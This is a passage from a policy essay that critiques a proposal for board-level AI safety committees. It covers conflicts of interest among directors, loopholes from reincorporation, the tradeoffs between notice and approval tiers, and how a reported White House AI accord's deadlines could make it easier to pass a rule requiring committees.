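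The proposed committee is also weaker than OpenAI's SSC, because Fan and Nguyen don't give it the power to halt releases. The SSC existed throughout the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, so having a committee isn't enough.

Finding suitable members could be difficult too. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could keep a list of candidates, but the association's members invest in the companies the candidates would oversee. A director can also have interests in a company without working there. Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both of OpenAI's boards, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

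A law about startups might also miss Google and Meta, and a company can reincorporate in a state without the requirement. A better rule would base the duty on a company's revenue and the size of the models it trains, as the frontier AI laws do.

The notice tier would still be useful without such a duty. A company that wanted to close its safety committee would have to explain its decision publicly and wait a month, and some companies might reconsider. But the approval tier would be hard to defend. A company that had voluntarily given a committee the power to halt releases would need a regulator's consent to take it back, while a rival that had never granted that power would not. This would discourage careful companies from granting it. Legislators should therefore require approval only if they also require every large developer to have a body with that power.

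The White House accord may make it easier to pass a rule requiring companies to have a committee. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the signatories said they were committed to the accord's controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required of companies". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord on 3 December 2026. The six companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

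If the companies meet those dates, a law requiring a committee would demand little more of them. The accord as reported doesn't give the committee the power to halt releases, so legislators would have to add it. They could also ask each company to register its committee's mandate soon after the first meeting, before the committee has had much chance to obstruct anyone.
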